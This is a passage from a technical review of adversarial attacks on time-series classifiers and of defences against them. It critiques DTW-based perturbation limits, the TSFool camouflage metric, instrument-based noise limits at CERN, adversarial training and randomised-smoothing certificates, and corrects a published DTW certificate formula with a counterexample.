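The paper doesn't say which norm this ε limits. If it is the ℓ2 norm, the two figures are directly comparable. But the CleverHans library, which supplied the attacks, uses ℓ∞ by default. Under ℓ∞, an FGSM change of 2 per value in a series with 100 steps and three channels has a Euclidean length of 2 × √300, or about 35. That would strengthen the case against these attacks, but the case would rest on the enormous size of the changes and offer little guidance on which distance to use.

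The comparison also includes no DTW distances. If both distances are calculated with a square root, the DTW distance between two series never exceeds the Euclidean distance, so the same pairs from different classes are also at most 2 apart under DTW, and possibly much closer. To show an advantage for DTW, Belkhouja and colleagues would need to compare the DTW distance between classes with the DTW distance that a successful attack requires. They should also give typical distances, because the closest pair in a large dataset may be a labelling error or a borderline case, such as sitting and standing still.

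### What the superset theorem proves

Belkhouja and colleagues support DTW with a theorem as well. For any series X and limit δ, it states that

{X′ : ‖X − X′‖₂² ≤ δ} ⊂ {X′ : DTW(X, X′) ≤ δ}.

DTW admits every series that the squared Euclidean distance admits, because the DTW distance never exceeds the squared Euclidean distance. It also admits some others.

The second part is not always true. For X = (0, 1, 2), any path that skips part of the diagonal has to match two different values of X with a single value of X′, which gives a distance of at least 0.5. With δ = 0.4, the DTW limit therefore allows exactly the same series as the Euclidean limit. The published proof fails in such cases because it finds a series whose Euclidean distance exceeds its DTW distance, then assumes that the Euclidean distance also exceeds δ. In practice, a small DTW limit on a series that changes at every step may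 allow no useful warping and so reduce the attack to an ordinary ℓ2 attack.

When the DTW set is larger, the theorem gives no information about the extra series. Belkhouja and colleagues take the theorem as a sign that DTW suits time series, but a measure that put every pair of series at distance zero would also satisfy it, and would admit every series of every class.

The theorem weakens the argument from the scaling plots. At the same δ, DTW admits every series that the Euclidean limit admits, so it can preserve labels better only with a smaller δ. DTW may have an advantage if it shrinks distances within a class more than distances between classes, which leaves room for a limit between the two. Whether it does so depends on the dataset, especially on what timing means in that data.

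### When timing carries the label

DTW is sensitive to the order of events. The miniature bell and funnel, which TSA-STAT's summary statistics do not distinguish, have a squared DTW distance of 4, so any δ below 4 would rule out the funnel as an altered version of the bell. DTW is much less sensitive to how long events last and how far apart they are.

For example, the recording (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) has two pulses, four steps apart. The table compares it with three altered copies, using squared differences.

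| Altered copy | Steps between pulses | Squared Euclidean | DTW, no window | DTW, window of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In the first copy, the second pulse comes two steps early. Unlimited DTW matches the three zeros between the original pulses with the single zero between the new ones, so the distance is 0 and no choice of δ can exclude this copy. If the pulses are heartbeats and each step lasts 0.2 seconds, the interval between beats has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4 seconds, and the heart rate has risen from 75 to 150 beats per minute.

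A warping window of one step solves the problem for this copy. The second original pulse can no longer be matched to its counterpart, so both pulses are matched to zeros and the squared cost rises to 2.

The second copy passes the test with the same window, even though the interval between its pulses has halved. Its first pulse comes one step late and its second one step early, so neither moves further than the window allows. A window of w steps limits how far each event can move, but two events that move in opposite directions can change the interval between them by up to 2w steps. A tester who can tolerate a change of only one step in the interval would have to set w to 0, which rules out warping.

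The third copy delays both pulses by one step and keeps the rhythm, but its unlimited DTW distance from the original is larger than that of the other two copies. This happens only because DTW has to pair the last value of one series with the last value of the other. If both series had one more zero at the end, the distance would be 0.

A distance that penalises warping can help. Amerced DTW with ω = 0.5 gives a distance of 2 for each of the first two copies, and 1 for a shared delay of one step when the recording has room for it. A more reliable check is to locate the pulses in both series, measure the intervals between them, and reject any altered copy whose intervals have changed by more than a cardiologist would accept.

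The same problem arises wherever duration or rate defines the class. In Morse code, a dot and a dash differ only in length, and unlimited DTW gives them a distance of 0. Finnish *tuli* (fire) and *tuuli* (wind) differ in the length of one vowel. A classifier of household appliances may depend on how long each one stays on, and step rate helps distinguish walking from running.

Belkhouja and colleagues treat the small DTW distance between a signal and its Doppler-shifted version as a strength. That is reasonable if the task is to recognise a siren from a passing ambulance, but a radar system that classifies movement by speed needs to measure the Doppler shift. The DTW distance does reflect some changes in rate, because an extra pulse between the two in the example would add 1 to the distance. But it doesn't reflect changes in pace that leave the number and order of events the same.

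### Comparing the altered series with its class

The measures so far compare an altered series with its original. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, compare it with whole classes instead. Suppose an attack moves a series from class i to the wrong label j. Its camouflage coefficient is

C(X′) = (‖X′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖X′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ),

where mᵢ is the average of all the series in class i, and dᵢ is the average distance of those series from mᵢ. Dividing by dᵢ and dⱼ corrects for classes that are more spread out than others. If X′ is 3 from the centre of its own class and 5 from the centre of the other, with spreads of 4 and 5, the coefficient is 0.75 / 1 = 0.75. Wang and colleagues consider an attack a partial failure if the coefficient is above 1, because the altered series then resembles the wrong class more than its own.

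Their attack on recurrent networks, TSFool, aims for a low coefficient. It looks for a series that the network mislabels but a simpler stand-in model labels correctly. It then takes the closest series of the same class that the network labels correctly, moves it towards the mislabelled one until it almost reaches the decision boundary, and adds a little noise to push it across. The result lies near a straight line between two real members of the class.

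This does not guarantee realism when timing varies. The average of (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) is (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which has two weak pulses instead of one strong one. If the class consisted of the first two series, their average would have a coefficient of 0, the best possible value, although it looks like neither. Because the coefficient is a ratio, it can also miss series that are far from every class centre. In the earlier example, a series at distances of 30 and 50 from the two centres would also score 0.75.

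Wang and colleagues tested TSFool on ten univariate UCR datasets and report an average coefficient of 0.8147, the lowest of the ten attacks they compared. This average leaves out each attack's best and worst dataset. With all ten datasets included, TSFool averages 0.875, slightly worse than the 0.865 of the Boundary Attack, a query method that searches along the classifier's decision boundary. On two datasets of hand-bone outlines, TSFool's coefficients were 1.60 and 1.13, so it failed there by its designers' standard.

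Wang and colleagues showed 65 volunteers altered heartbeats from the ECG200 dataset in two studies of seven questions each. In the first, the volunteers judged whether a TSFool series better fitted its original class or the class the network had chosen. In the second, they judged whether the TSFool or the PGD version of the same heartbeat better fitted the original class.

| Study | Votes for the original class or for TSFool | Votes for the wrong class or for PGD | Neutral | Questions won |
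|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original or wrong class | 258 (57%) | 164 (36%) | 33 | 5 of 7 |
| TSFool or PGD | 396 (87%) | 45 (10%) | 14 | 7 of 7 |

Only the first study bears on label preservation, and its result is weak. For two of the seven heartbeats, 63% and 74% of the volunteers chose the wrong class, and a third was nearly tied at 31 votes to 28. If a coin toss decided the majority vote for each heartbeat, the majority would be right for five or more of the seven 23% of the time. The large number of volunteers does not make up for the small number of heartbeats. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often people placed unaltered heartbeats in the right class. If that figure were also 57%, the alterations would not have reduced accuracy.

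In the second study, the volunteers clearly preferred TSFool to PGD, but PGD made much larger changes. On ECG200, its average change was 9.22% of the data's range, compared with 4.41% for TSFool, so the volunteers may simply have preferred the smaller change. Carlini-Wagner would have been a better comparison, because its average change on this dataset was also 4.41% but its coefficient was 0.95, compared with 0.63 for TSFool. If the volunteers had preferred TSFool to Carlini-Wagner, that would have shown that the coefficient measures something besides the size of the change.

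The size of the changes also explains most of the difference in DTW distance. On ECG200, the average DTW distance from the original was 0.6397 for TSFool and 1.1685 for PGD. PGD's distance was 1.8 times as large, and its changes were 2.1 times as large by the pointwise measure, so DTW adds little to the pointwise norm here. Wang and colleagues don't give the DTW distance between healthy and diseased heartbeats either, so readers can't tell whether 0.64 is small.

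They also ran four anomaly detectors on the altered series from all ten datasets. Recall, the share of true anomalies that a detector finds, was 49% to 71% for PGD, 8% to 32% for TSFool, and 7% to 34% for Carlini-Wagner. TSFool and Carlini-Wagner, which both make small changes, were about equally hard to detect, although only TSFool aims for a low coefficient. An anomaly detector is an easy first check for strange-looking series, but it can't show whether a normal-looking series has moved into another class.

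### Limits set by the instrument

Another approach starts from the errors the sensor actually makes. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a classifier at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A crystal collimator is a bent crystal that steers stray particles away from the beam and into an absorber. This process, called channelling, works only at a precise angle, so operators rotate the crystal while two monitors record particle losses, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. A convolutional network then labels each stretch of the recording as channelling, partial channelling or none.

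The two monitors have two sources of noise. Each has its own electronics, and both respond to fluctuations in the same beam. Fink and colleagues therefore write the change to channel c at step t as

σ_c · (0.10 · uₜ + 0.02 · vₜ,c),

where σ_c is the channel's standard deviation and the attacker chooses u and v between −1 and 1. The beam term, uₜ, is the same for both channels. The electronic term, vₜ,c, can differ. The factors 0.10 and 0.02 come from an analysis of ordinary recordings, and Fink and colleagues regard them as a cautious upper limit on plausible noise.

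Each channel can change by at most 0.12 standard deviations, and the two changes can differ by at most 0.04. An ordinary ℓ∞ limit of 0.12 would let them differ by up to 0.24. The tighter limit helps keep the label correct, because successful channelling typically shows up as a fall in losses at the crystal and a sharp rise at the absorber. With the ordinary limit, an attacker could imitate or hide part of that contrast.

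The true label here is determined by the crystal's angle, which sensor noise can't change, so a limit based on the instrument is better justified than a DTW limit chosen by eye. The result still depends on the noise estimate. The network's prediction stayed the same under attack on 79.4% of test windows with these factors, on 87.2% with factors half as large, and on 39.2% with factors twice as large.

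The study also shows how attacks can produce impossible series by altering the data after preprocessing, as many attack tools do. The classifier z-normalises each window and adds zeros at the start to reach a fixed length. Suppose a normalised window is (−1, 1, −1, 1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raising the last value to 1.1 changes the mean to 0.025. No raw recording can produce that window, because normalisation always gives a mean of 0. Fink and colleagues avoid this by altering the raw signal and passing the gradient back through the preprocessing.

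They ran PGD with two software tools, Foolbox and ART. The next table gives the percentage of test windows on which the attack failed, first as the tool reported it and then after Fink and colleagues checked each altered window against the real preprocessing and the noise limits.

| What the attack could alter | Tool | Reported | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal, full noise model | Foolbox | 79.4 | 79.4 |
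| Raw signal, full noise model | ART | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| The same, plus the added zeros | ART | 71.6 | 91.9 |
| Normalised data, one limit for all values | Foolbox | 9.5 | 76.7 |
| The same, normalised again afterwards | Foolbox | 66.9 | 66.9 |

The fourth row's reported figure makes the network look almost defenceless, although most of the altered windows could never occur. The limits have to be part of the search, because discarding impossible windows at the end is also misleading. When the attack could alter the added zeros, some of its changes were wasted on them, and the checked result of 91.9% makes the network look more robust than the 83.8% from the proper attack does.

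The checked figures in the last two rows are unexpectedly lower than the 79.4% for the full noise model. If all the surviving windows obeyed that model, the main attack must have missed some valid errors. Another explanation is that the check covered the zeros and each channel's own limit, as Fink and colleagues describe it, but not the link between the channels.

When a classifier reads live data in overlapping windows, an altered measurement must also have the same value in every window that contains it. Fink and colleagues found a single perturbation that met this condition and changed the classifier's output from channelling to partial channelling across a run of neighbouring windows. Altering each window separately would not show that a whole run can be changed in this way.

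Instrument limits apply to timing too. A sensor clock that is wrong by 50 parts per million drifts by half a millisecond in ten seconds, which is a twentieth of a step at 100 measurements per second. That error is too small to justify any warping window, so the window has to be justified by natural variation in the process, such as people making the same gesture at different speeds.

### A procedure for checking realism

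The tester should first list the changes that leave the label intact, with help from someone who knows the data. For a hand gesture, the list might include a later start and a pace up to 20% slower, but exclude a pause in the middle. For a heart rhythm, it might include shifting the whole recording earlier or later, but exclude any change in the intervals between beats.

The tester should use the list of forbidden changes to set the warping window. A window that gives the best nearest-neighbour accuracy is a useful starting point, but the tester should narrow it if it allows a forbidden change. If intervals matter, the tester should also directly limit how much they can change, because a window can allow two points to shift in opposite directions.

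The tester then calibrates δ on the training data by computing the distance from each series to the nearest other series of the same class and to the nearest series of a different class. The numbers below are invented and assume a gesture dataset, a window of five steps, and a square root on both distances.

| Invented figures | Euclidean | DTW |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance to the nearest series of the same class | 3.0 | 1.1 |
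| Distance to the nearest series of another class, 5th percentile | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Half of the second row, as a first choice of limit | 1.2 | 0.9 |

In this invented dataset, a typical series is further from its own class (3.0) than some series are from another class (2.4) under the Euclidean distance. Under DTW, it is closer (1.1 against 1.8), so DTW matches the classes better here. It would lose that advantage if the 1.8 were 0.9. The DTW limit is lower than the Euclidean limit of 1.2, and using 1.2 for DTW would reduce the margin.

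The distance is halved because a series that starts 1.8 from the nearest series of another class and moves by less than 0.9 should still be closer to its original than to the other class. The triangle inequality guarantees this for the Euclidean distance but not for DTW, so the tester also has to compute the DTW distance from each altered series to the other classes. About 5% of the series will be closer than 1.8 to another class, and they need a smaller limit.

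Calibration on real series doesn't show how the limit handles artificial changes, so the tester should also test it on altered series with known labels. For example, the limit should accept gestures that start late and reject gestures that contain a pause. If it accepts both, a smaller δ may help. In the two-pulse example, no δ would help, and the tester would need a different window or distance measure.

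Altered series that pass should then go through the physical checks. Their values must stay within the sensor's range and resolution, and their jumps and frequency content should be no more extreme than those of unaltered series. Related channels should move together as they do in real recordings.

Experts should check the series last because their time is expensive. They should see altered and unaltered series in random order, without knowing which is which, and give each one a label or say that they can't tell. Asking them which series look altered would instead test whether the changes are visible. The number of series matters more than the number of experts. If none of 100 altered series has lost its label, the true rate of lost labels is probably below 3% (the 95% upper limit), but if only seven were checked, it could still be as high as 35%. People can't read motion-sensor traces, so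 for these a volunteer could try to perform the altered movement on camera, or the tester could use simulated data whose rules determine the label.

The report should show how many series pass each step. In another invented example, an attack fools the classifier on 80 of 100 correctly labelled series. Of these, 66 are within δ, and 58 of those also pass the physical checks. Experts give 45 of the 58 their original label, assign 5 to another class and can't decide on 8. The success rate with a confirmed label is 45%, while the 80% measures only how easily the classifier's output changes. For the remaining series, the report should also list the DTW distance with its window and cost function, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, a measure of smoothness and the largest change in any interval that matters. Readers who disagree with one limit can then apply another.

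## Training and certifying classifiers against warped series

A defender can train a classifier on altered series, which is called adversarial training, or try to prove that no series within a stated distance of the input changes the classifier's decision. Adversarial training is more common, but it gives no guarantee against attacks not used in training. The proof, called a certificate, covers only one distance measure and usually only small changes.

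### Training on DTW-AR examples

Adversarial training adds altered series to the training data with their original labels. This is harmful if the alteration has changed the true class. Suppose a training set contains ten real funnels and ten bells that an attack has turned into funnels. The altered bells keep the label "bell", so the same shape appears under two labels and the network has no way to choose between them. Its accuracy on unaltered funnels then falls. In tests by Belkhouja and colleagues, training on examples from each of the Euclidean attacks lowered accuracy on unaltered series in at least one dataset.

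They compared training on DTW-AR examples with training on random warps, which drop random time steps and stretch the rest to the original length. The table gives percent accuracy on unaltered series, random warps and DTW-AR examples, in that order. The "Ordinary" column gives only the accuracy on unaltered series, for a network trained on unaltered data.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Trained on random warps | Trained on DTW-AR |
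|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 40 | 42 / 42 / 29 | 42 / 38 / 82 |
| Epilepsy | 95 | 90 / 90 / 26 | 98 / 93 / 96 |
| ERing | 94 | 90 / 89 / 43 | 96 / 90 / 99 |
| Heartbeat | 70 | 70 / 68 / 20 | 75 / 72 / 96 |
| RacketSports | 86 | 86 / 83 / 52 | 86 / 80 / 92 |

Training on DTW-AR's adversarial examples never lowered clean accuracy, which suggests that most of them kept their true labels. The largest gain was on Heartbeat, from 70% to 75%, or about ten of the 205 test series. But about 72% of the recordings in that dataset are abnormal, so labelling every recording abnormal would be nearly as accurate.

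Random warps rarely fool either network, but on four of the five datasets DTW-AR examples fool the network trained on random warps most of the time. Random warping is therefore a poor substitute for an attack, both in training and in testing.

On four datasets, the network trained with DTW-AR was more accurate on attacked series than on unaltered ones. On AtrialFibrillation, its accuracy nearly doubled, from 42% to 82%. An attack aimed at this network should not raise its accuracy, so Belkhouja and colleagues probably made the examples against the original network and reused them. In a related test, they kept only examples that had fooled the original network. The retrained network may also have learned to recognise the perturbation, since DTW-AR pushes a series in a direction that depends on its class.

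To measure robustness, a tester would have to rerun DTW-AR on the retrained network and count only results within an exact DTW limit. The original attack reached its chosen label on every series when it had the network's gradients, so a new run might also succeed often.

The settings used to make the training examples also matter. Belkhouja and colleagues varied α₂, the weight that pushes examples away from the original in Euclidean distance, between 0 and 1. With α₂ fixed at 0, the network could not resist all DTW-AR attacks. Using only nonzero values gave the worst results, because the training set then had no examples that were also close to the original in Euclidean distance.

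Making the examples is slow. The reported time for the slowest dataset is 28.3 minutes per series. At that rate, making one altered copy of each of Heartbeat's 204 training series would take four days if they were made one at a time.

### RO-TS and the global alignment kernel

RO-TS (robust training for time series) updates the attack and the network in turn instead of adding finished examples to the data. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, give each training series Xᵢ its own perturbation pᵢ and look for network weights W that solve

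min over W, max over p, of the average of J(Xᵢ + pᵢ, yᵢ; W) − λ · D(Xᵢ, Xᵢ + pᵢ).

The perturbations try to raise the loss J without moving far from the original, and the weights try to lower it. The distance D comes from the global alignment kernel, k, which adds up a contribution from every alignment path:

k(X, Y) = Σ_P e^(−cost(P)/ν),  D = −ν · log k.

This is the soft-DTW formula with ν in place of γ, except that RO-TS uses unsquared distances between matched steps. Like soft-DTW, D can be far below the DTW distance unless ν is small, so it is useful as a penalty but not for checking whether a series is within a DTW limit.

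RO-TS also does not enforce a limit during training. Belkhouja and colleagues start from a version with a fixed maximum distance and replace that limit with the penalty λ · D, which they call equivalent. At best, the two are equivalent only if λ is right for each series. With one λ for all of them, a series whose loss rises steeply is changed more than one whose loss hardly rises.

Computing k exactly requires filling the whole cost matrix at every training step, so RO-TS estimates it by sampling a few alignment paths. The estimate is correct on average, but its logarithm is not. If the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 3, its average is 2, whose logarithm is 0.69, but the average of the two logarithms is only 0.55. RO-TS therefore keeps a running average of the estimates for each series and uses that in the gradient.

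The computation per step then grows in proportion to the length of the series instead of its square. Belkhouja and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the training loss comes within any ε of the best achievable value in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², so halving the gap takes about four times as many steps.

Sampling may still work poorly when ν is small. Two series of 100 steps have more than 10⁷⁴ alignment paths, and at ν = 1 a path with a cost of 5 contributes about 10¹⁹ times as much to k as one with a cost of 50. A few random paths will usually miss the low-cost paths, so the running average could take a long time to converge.

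Belkhouja and colleagues report that RO-TS produced more robust networks than earlier methods based on data augmentation or special loss functions, and that the alignment kernel worked better than Euclidean distance. Like DTW-AR training, RO-TS does not certify the finished network.

### Defences from 2025

Han developed a defence based on data augmentation that needs less computation. It trains six copies of a network, five of which alter each input before classifying it. They add jitter to random steps, set random steps to zero, set whole segments to zero, add Gaussian noise, or smooth the series. The defence then averages the six outputs.

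On the 128 UCR datasets, this raised InceptionTime's clean accuracy from 82.3% to 83.9% and its accuracy under PGD from 43.7% to 55.9%. Adversarial training with PGD reached 53.8% under the same attack and took more than three times as long to train. Under BIM, adversarial training did better, with 57.7% against 54.3%. A single network that picks an alteration at random for each pass did much worse, and its clean accuracy fell to 62.1%.

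All six attacks in the test add values to the series, and none warps it. The test also favours the defence because most of the copies draw new random alterations at every pass, so each iteration of an attack computes its gradient on a slightly different classifier. Han's theoretical argument relies on this mismatch. An attacker who knows about it can average the gradient over many random draws before each move, but Han's attacks don't do this. A plain average of six unaltered networks would have been a useful control, because averaging alone often improves accuracy.

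ReLATE+, a system by Kocal and colleagues, chooses among existing networks. It checks incoming data for signs of an attack and predicts which of two families the attack belongs to. It then finds the most similar dataset in a stored collection, trains the three networks that best resisted attack on that dataset, and keeps the best one. It identified the attack family correctly in 88.7% of cases. On fully attacked data, the attack success rate against the chosen network was on average only 1.9 percentage points higher than against the best of 14 networks.

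The chosen network can be close to the best available and still not be robust. On the gesture dataset UWave, attacks against it succeeded 42.9% of the time. One of the two detectors also flagged every unaltered series in BasicMotions, and because ReLATE+ uses the higher of the two detectors' scores, it treated the clean data as fully attacked.

Kocal and colleagues tested seven standard attacks, none of which uses warping or is designed to avoid the detectors. A short delay leaves the strength of each frequency almost unchanged, so a Fourier-based detector could easily miss it. An attacker who knows the defence could also include the detection score in the attack's loss.

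### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one whose predictions can be certified. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a series, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the series shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't much change the share of copies that receive each label.

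If the top label has a probability of at least p_A under the noise, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. For p_A = 0.9 it is 1.28, so σ = 0.4 gives a radius of 0.51. In practice, p_A is a cautious estimate from a limited number of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability instead of certainty.

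In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to enlarge the radius by making the votes more consistent. They trained one network on noisy series in which each time step had a 10% chance of being set to zero. At test time, they applied five fixed masks to each noisy copy, averaged the five outputs, and counted the result as one vote. This imitates an ensemble of five networks in about a fifth of the training time.

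The next table shows the average certified radius and the accuracy in percent for InceptionTime at σ = 0.4.

| Dataset | One network | Five networks | One network, five masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.243 / 59.5 | 0.361 / 61.7 | 0.532 / 58.5 |
| CricketX | 0.814 / 83.1 | 0.862 / 84.6 | 0.862 / 84.4 |
| SyntheticControl | 0.902 / 99.7 | 0.912 / 99.7 | 0.808 / 84.0 |

Masking more than doubled the radius on ChlorineConcentration and matched the five-network ensemble on CricketX. On SyntheticControl, it reduced both the radius and the accuracy. Dong and colleagues also found that masks often worsened the results of a network with recurrent layers, which they attribute to the network's sensitivity to missing values.

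Their certificate uses a looser formula than the one above. At p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.4, it gives a radius of about 0.41 instead of 0.51 when the second label has all the remaining probability. Using the formula above would enlarge such radii without changing the network.

More noise also produces larger radii, but larger radii don't necessarily mean a better classifier. On ChlorineConcentration, raising σ to 1.6 gave average radii above 3, while accuracy fell to about 55%. A network that gives nearly every series the same label is extremely stable, but its certificate doesn't show whether the label is right.

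Dong and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifiers with an ℓ2 version of PGD. On ChlorineConcentration, changes of length 0.5 succeeded against 99% of series when the classifier had no defence, 79% with one smoothed network, and 47% with masks. Changes of length 1 succeeded against 84% with masks. On CricketX, masks gave no advantage over one smoothed network at length 1, with attack success rates of 33% for masks and 32% for the single network.

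These radii are small compared with the changes made by the attacks in earlier sections. An FGSM change of 0.1 at each of ChlorineConcentration's 166 steps has an ℓ2 norm of 1.29, more than twice the best average radius for that dataset in the table. Warping can create even larger distances. The one-peak series in the DTW section, for example, is at an ℓ2 distance of 2 from its shifted copy.

### From an ℓ2 radius to a DTW radius

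Liu and colleagues extended smoothing to DTW for anomaly detectors, which score each window of a series and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. They add noise to many copies of the window and use the median score. If 97.7% of the noisy scores are below the threshold, no change to the window with an ℓ2 norm of up to r = 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, can raise the median above the threshold.

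The step from r to a DTW radius uses Keogh's lower bound, a quick-to-compute underestimate of DTW with a warping window of w steps. For each step t, Uₜ and Lₜ are the highest and lowest values of X within w steps of t. They form an envelope around X. DTW has to match every value of X′ with a value of X inside the window, so a value outside the envelope differs from its match by at least its distance from the envelope. The lower bound is the square root of the sum of these squared distances.

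For the series with one peak and w = 1, the envelope is as follows. The slack, Δₜ, is the distance from xₜ to the further edge of the envelope.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper edge, U | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower edge, L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slack, Δ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The copy with the shifted peak, (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0), lies inside the envelope, so its lower bound is 0. The jittered copy from the DTW section has a lower bound of 1 and a DTW distance of 1.32 after taking the square root.

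Liu and colleagues then look for the smallest lower bound on DTW distance, e, among all series outside the ℓ2 ball of radius r. Any series with a DTW distance below e must lie inside the ball, where the smoothing certificate applies.

This gives a radius of 0 unless r exceeds R = √(ΣΔₜ²), the distance from X to the furthest corner of the envelope. If r is smaller than R, a series can lie outside the ball but inside the envelope, where the lower bound is 0. In the example, R is √5 (about 2.24). For any r below 2, even a better method of this kind would give a radius of 0, because the shifted copy is outside the ball and its DTW distance from X is exactly 0.

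The experiments used windows of 50 steps, w = 4, σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies. With that many copies and the stated confidence of 99.9%, r cannot exceed about 1.23. The DTW radius is therefore positive only if the root-mean-square slack is below 0.17 for a series with one channel, or below 0.035 for the 25 channels of SMAP, a dataset of spacecraft telemetry.

The certificate thus mainly covers stretches where the signal hardly changes for several steps. In a completely flat stretch, R is 0, but the DTW distance equals the Euclidean distance, so the DTW certificate adds nothing to the ordinary one. The DTW certificate also covers only warping within the window, so with w = 4 it does not cover a delay of five steps.

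### An error in the formula

For r above R, Liu and colleagues give the DTW radius as

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M,

where M is the largest slack at any step. This is generally too large. The correct minimum of Keogh's lower bound outside the ball is

e = r − R.

Every point in the envelope is within R of X, so a series more than r from X is more than r − R from all of them. The series at distance r from X in the direction of the envelope's furthest corner is exactly r − R from the envelope.

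The full proof in the paper's appendix assumes that the smallest change that leaves the ball uses up the slack at every step and then puts all the remaining change on a single step. A smaller change is enough if the remainder is spread over all steps in proportion to their slack. The two formulas agree only when at most one step has any slack.

For the series 0, 1, 0, 1, … with 100 steps, w = 1 and r² = 108, every step has a slack of 1, so M = 1 and R = 10. The printed formula gives √9 − 1 = 2, while r − R is 0.39.

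The altered series 1.04, −0.04, 1.04, −0.04, … differs from the original by 1.04 at every step, so its squared ℓ2 distance is 108.16 and it lies outside the ball. Matching each altered value with the original value one step later gives an upper bound on its DTW distance. The 99 shifted pairs add 0.04² each and the pairs at the two ends add 1.04² each, for a total of 2.32. The DTW distance is therefore at most about 1.52, below the supposedly safe distance of 2.

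A simple detector is a counterexample to the theorem itself. Its score is the total rise above the original series at odd steps plus the total fall below it at even steps, divided by 10. The alarm threshold is √108, or about 10.39. Gaussian noise leaves the median score unchanged, and the ℓ2 radius of the original series is exactly √108. The printed formula therefore certifies the detector's decision up to a DTW distance of 2. But the altered series, at a DTW distance of at most 1.52, scores 10.4 and triggers an alarm.

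The appendix's extension to other norms has a larger error. It replaces R with the radius of the largest ball around X that fits inside the envelope. In this example that radius is 0, because every value of X lies on an edge of the envelope, so the "conservative" DTW radius would be 10.39. Using r − R restores the guarantee for the ℓ2 case but gives smaller radii.

### Tests on anomaly detectors

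Liu and colleagues applied the certificate to three detectors on eight datasets. At σ = 0.5, between 11% and almost 100% of windows received a positive radius, and the average radius ranged from 0.011 to 0.351. Because of the formula error, these figures are probably too high. Some are impossible under the stated settings even with the printed formula. The largest radius in the table is 2.35, but r itself cannot exceed 1.23. The experiments may have used other settings or a less cautious estimate.

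As the theory predicts, widening the warping window w reduced coverage, the share of data windows with a positive radius. For the detector COUTA on SMD, a dataset of server measurements, coverage fell from 82.8% at w = 2 to 71.1% at w = 10. With 200-step data windows, it fell from 48.5% to 33.3%.

COUTA's results on credit-card data show that a certificate alone does not establish that a detector is accurate. After smoothing, 99.9% of the windows had a positive radius, which guaranteed that small changes would not alter the detector's output. But the F1 score had fallen from 0.192 to 0.003, and the detector was consistently wrong about fraud.

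Liu and colleagues also ran DTW-AR against COUTA with a DTW budget of 1. The table gives F1 scores, and its last column comes from their separate test without an attack.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | ℓ2 defence, attacked | DTW defence, attacked | DTW defence, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 | 0.706 |
| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 | 0.624 |
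| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 | 0.598 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 | 0.949 |

The DTW defence had the highest score under attack on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues credit the DTW guarantee, but computing a certificate doesn't change a detector's decisions. The difference must come from how the two defences smooth the scores, for example the use of percentiles or the step that removes noise before scoring. The attack budget was larger than every radius the DTW defence certified for COUTA on these datasets, so the test can't show whether the certificates hold.

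The attack may not have targeted the defended detector. On MSL, the DTW defence scored higher with the attack than without it, and on UCR-1 the attack had almost no effect. Differences between runs could explain part of this, since the undefended detector's score on SMD without an attack is 0.575 in one table and 0.675 in another. A stronger test would compute the attack's gradients through the noise and the noise-removal step, and check every result with exact DTW.

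Liu and colleagues leave classification for future work, but the conversion from ℓ2 to DTW works for any classifier with an ℓ2 certificate. The resulting DTW radii would usually be zero. Dong and colleagues found an average ℓ2 radius of 0.862 on CricketX, whose series have 300 steps. That would give a positive DTW radius only if the slack averaged less than about 0.05 per step. Even with a warping window of one step, neighbouring values would have to be almost equal.

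Liu and colleagues suggest using tighter lower bounds. These would enlarge some radii, but not for a series that has a warped copy at a DTW distance of 0 outside the ℓ2 ball. Certifying such a series would require a classifier that is provably stable under warping, perhaps one whose output is a vote over its predictions for randomly warped copies as well as noisy ones.
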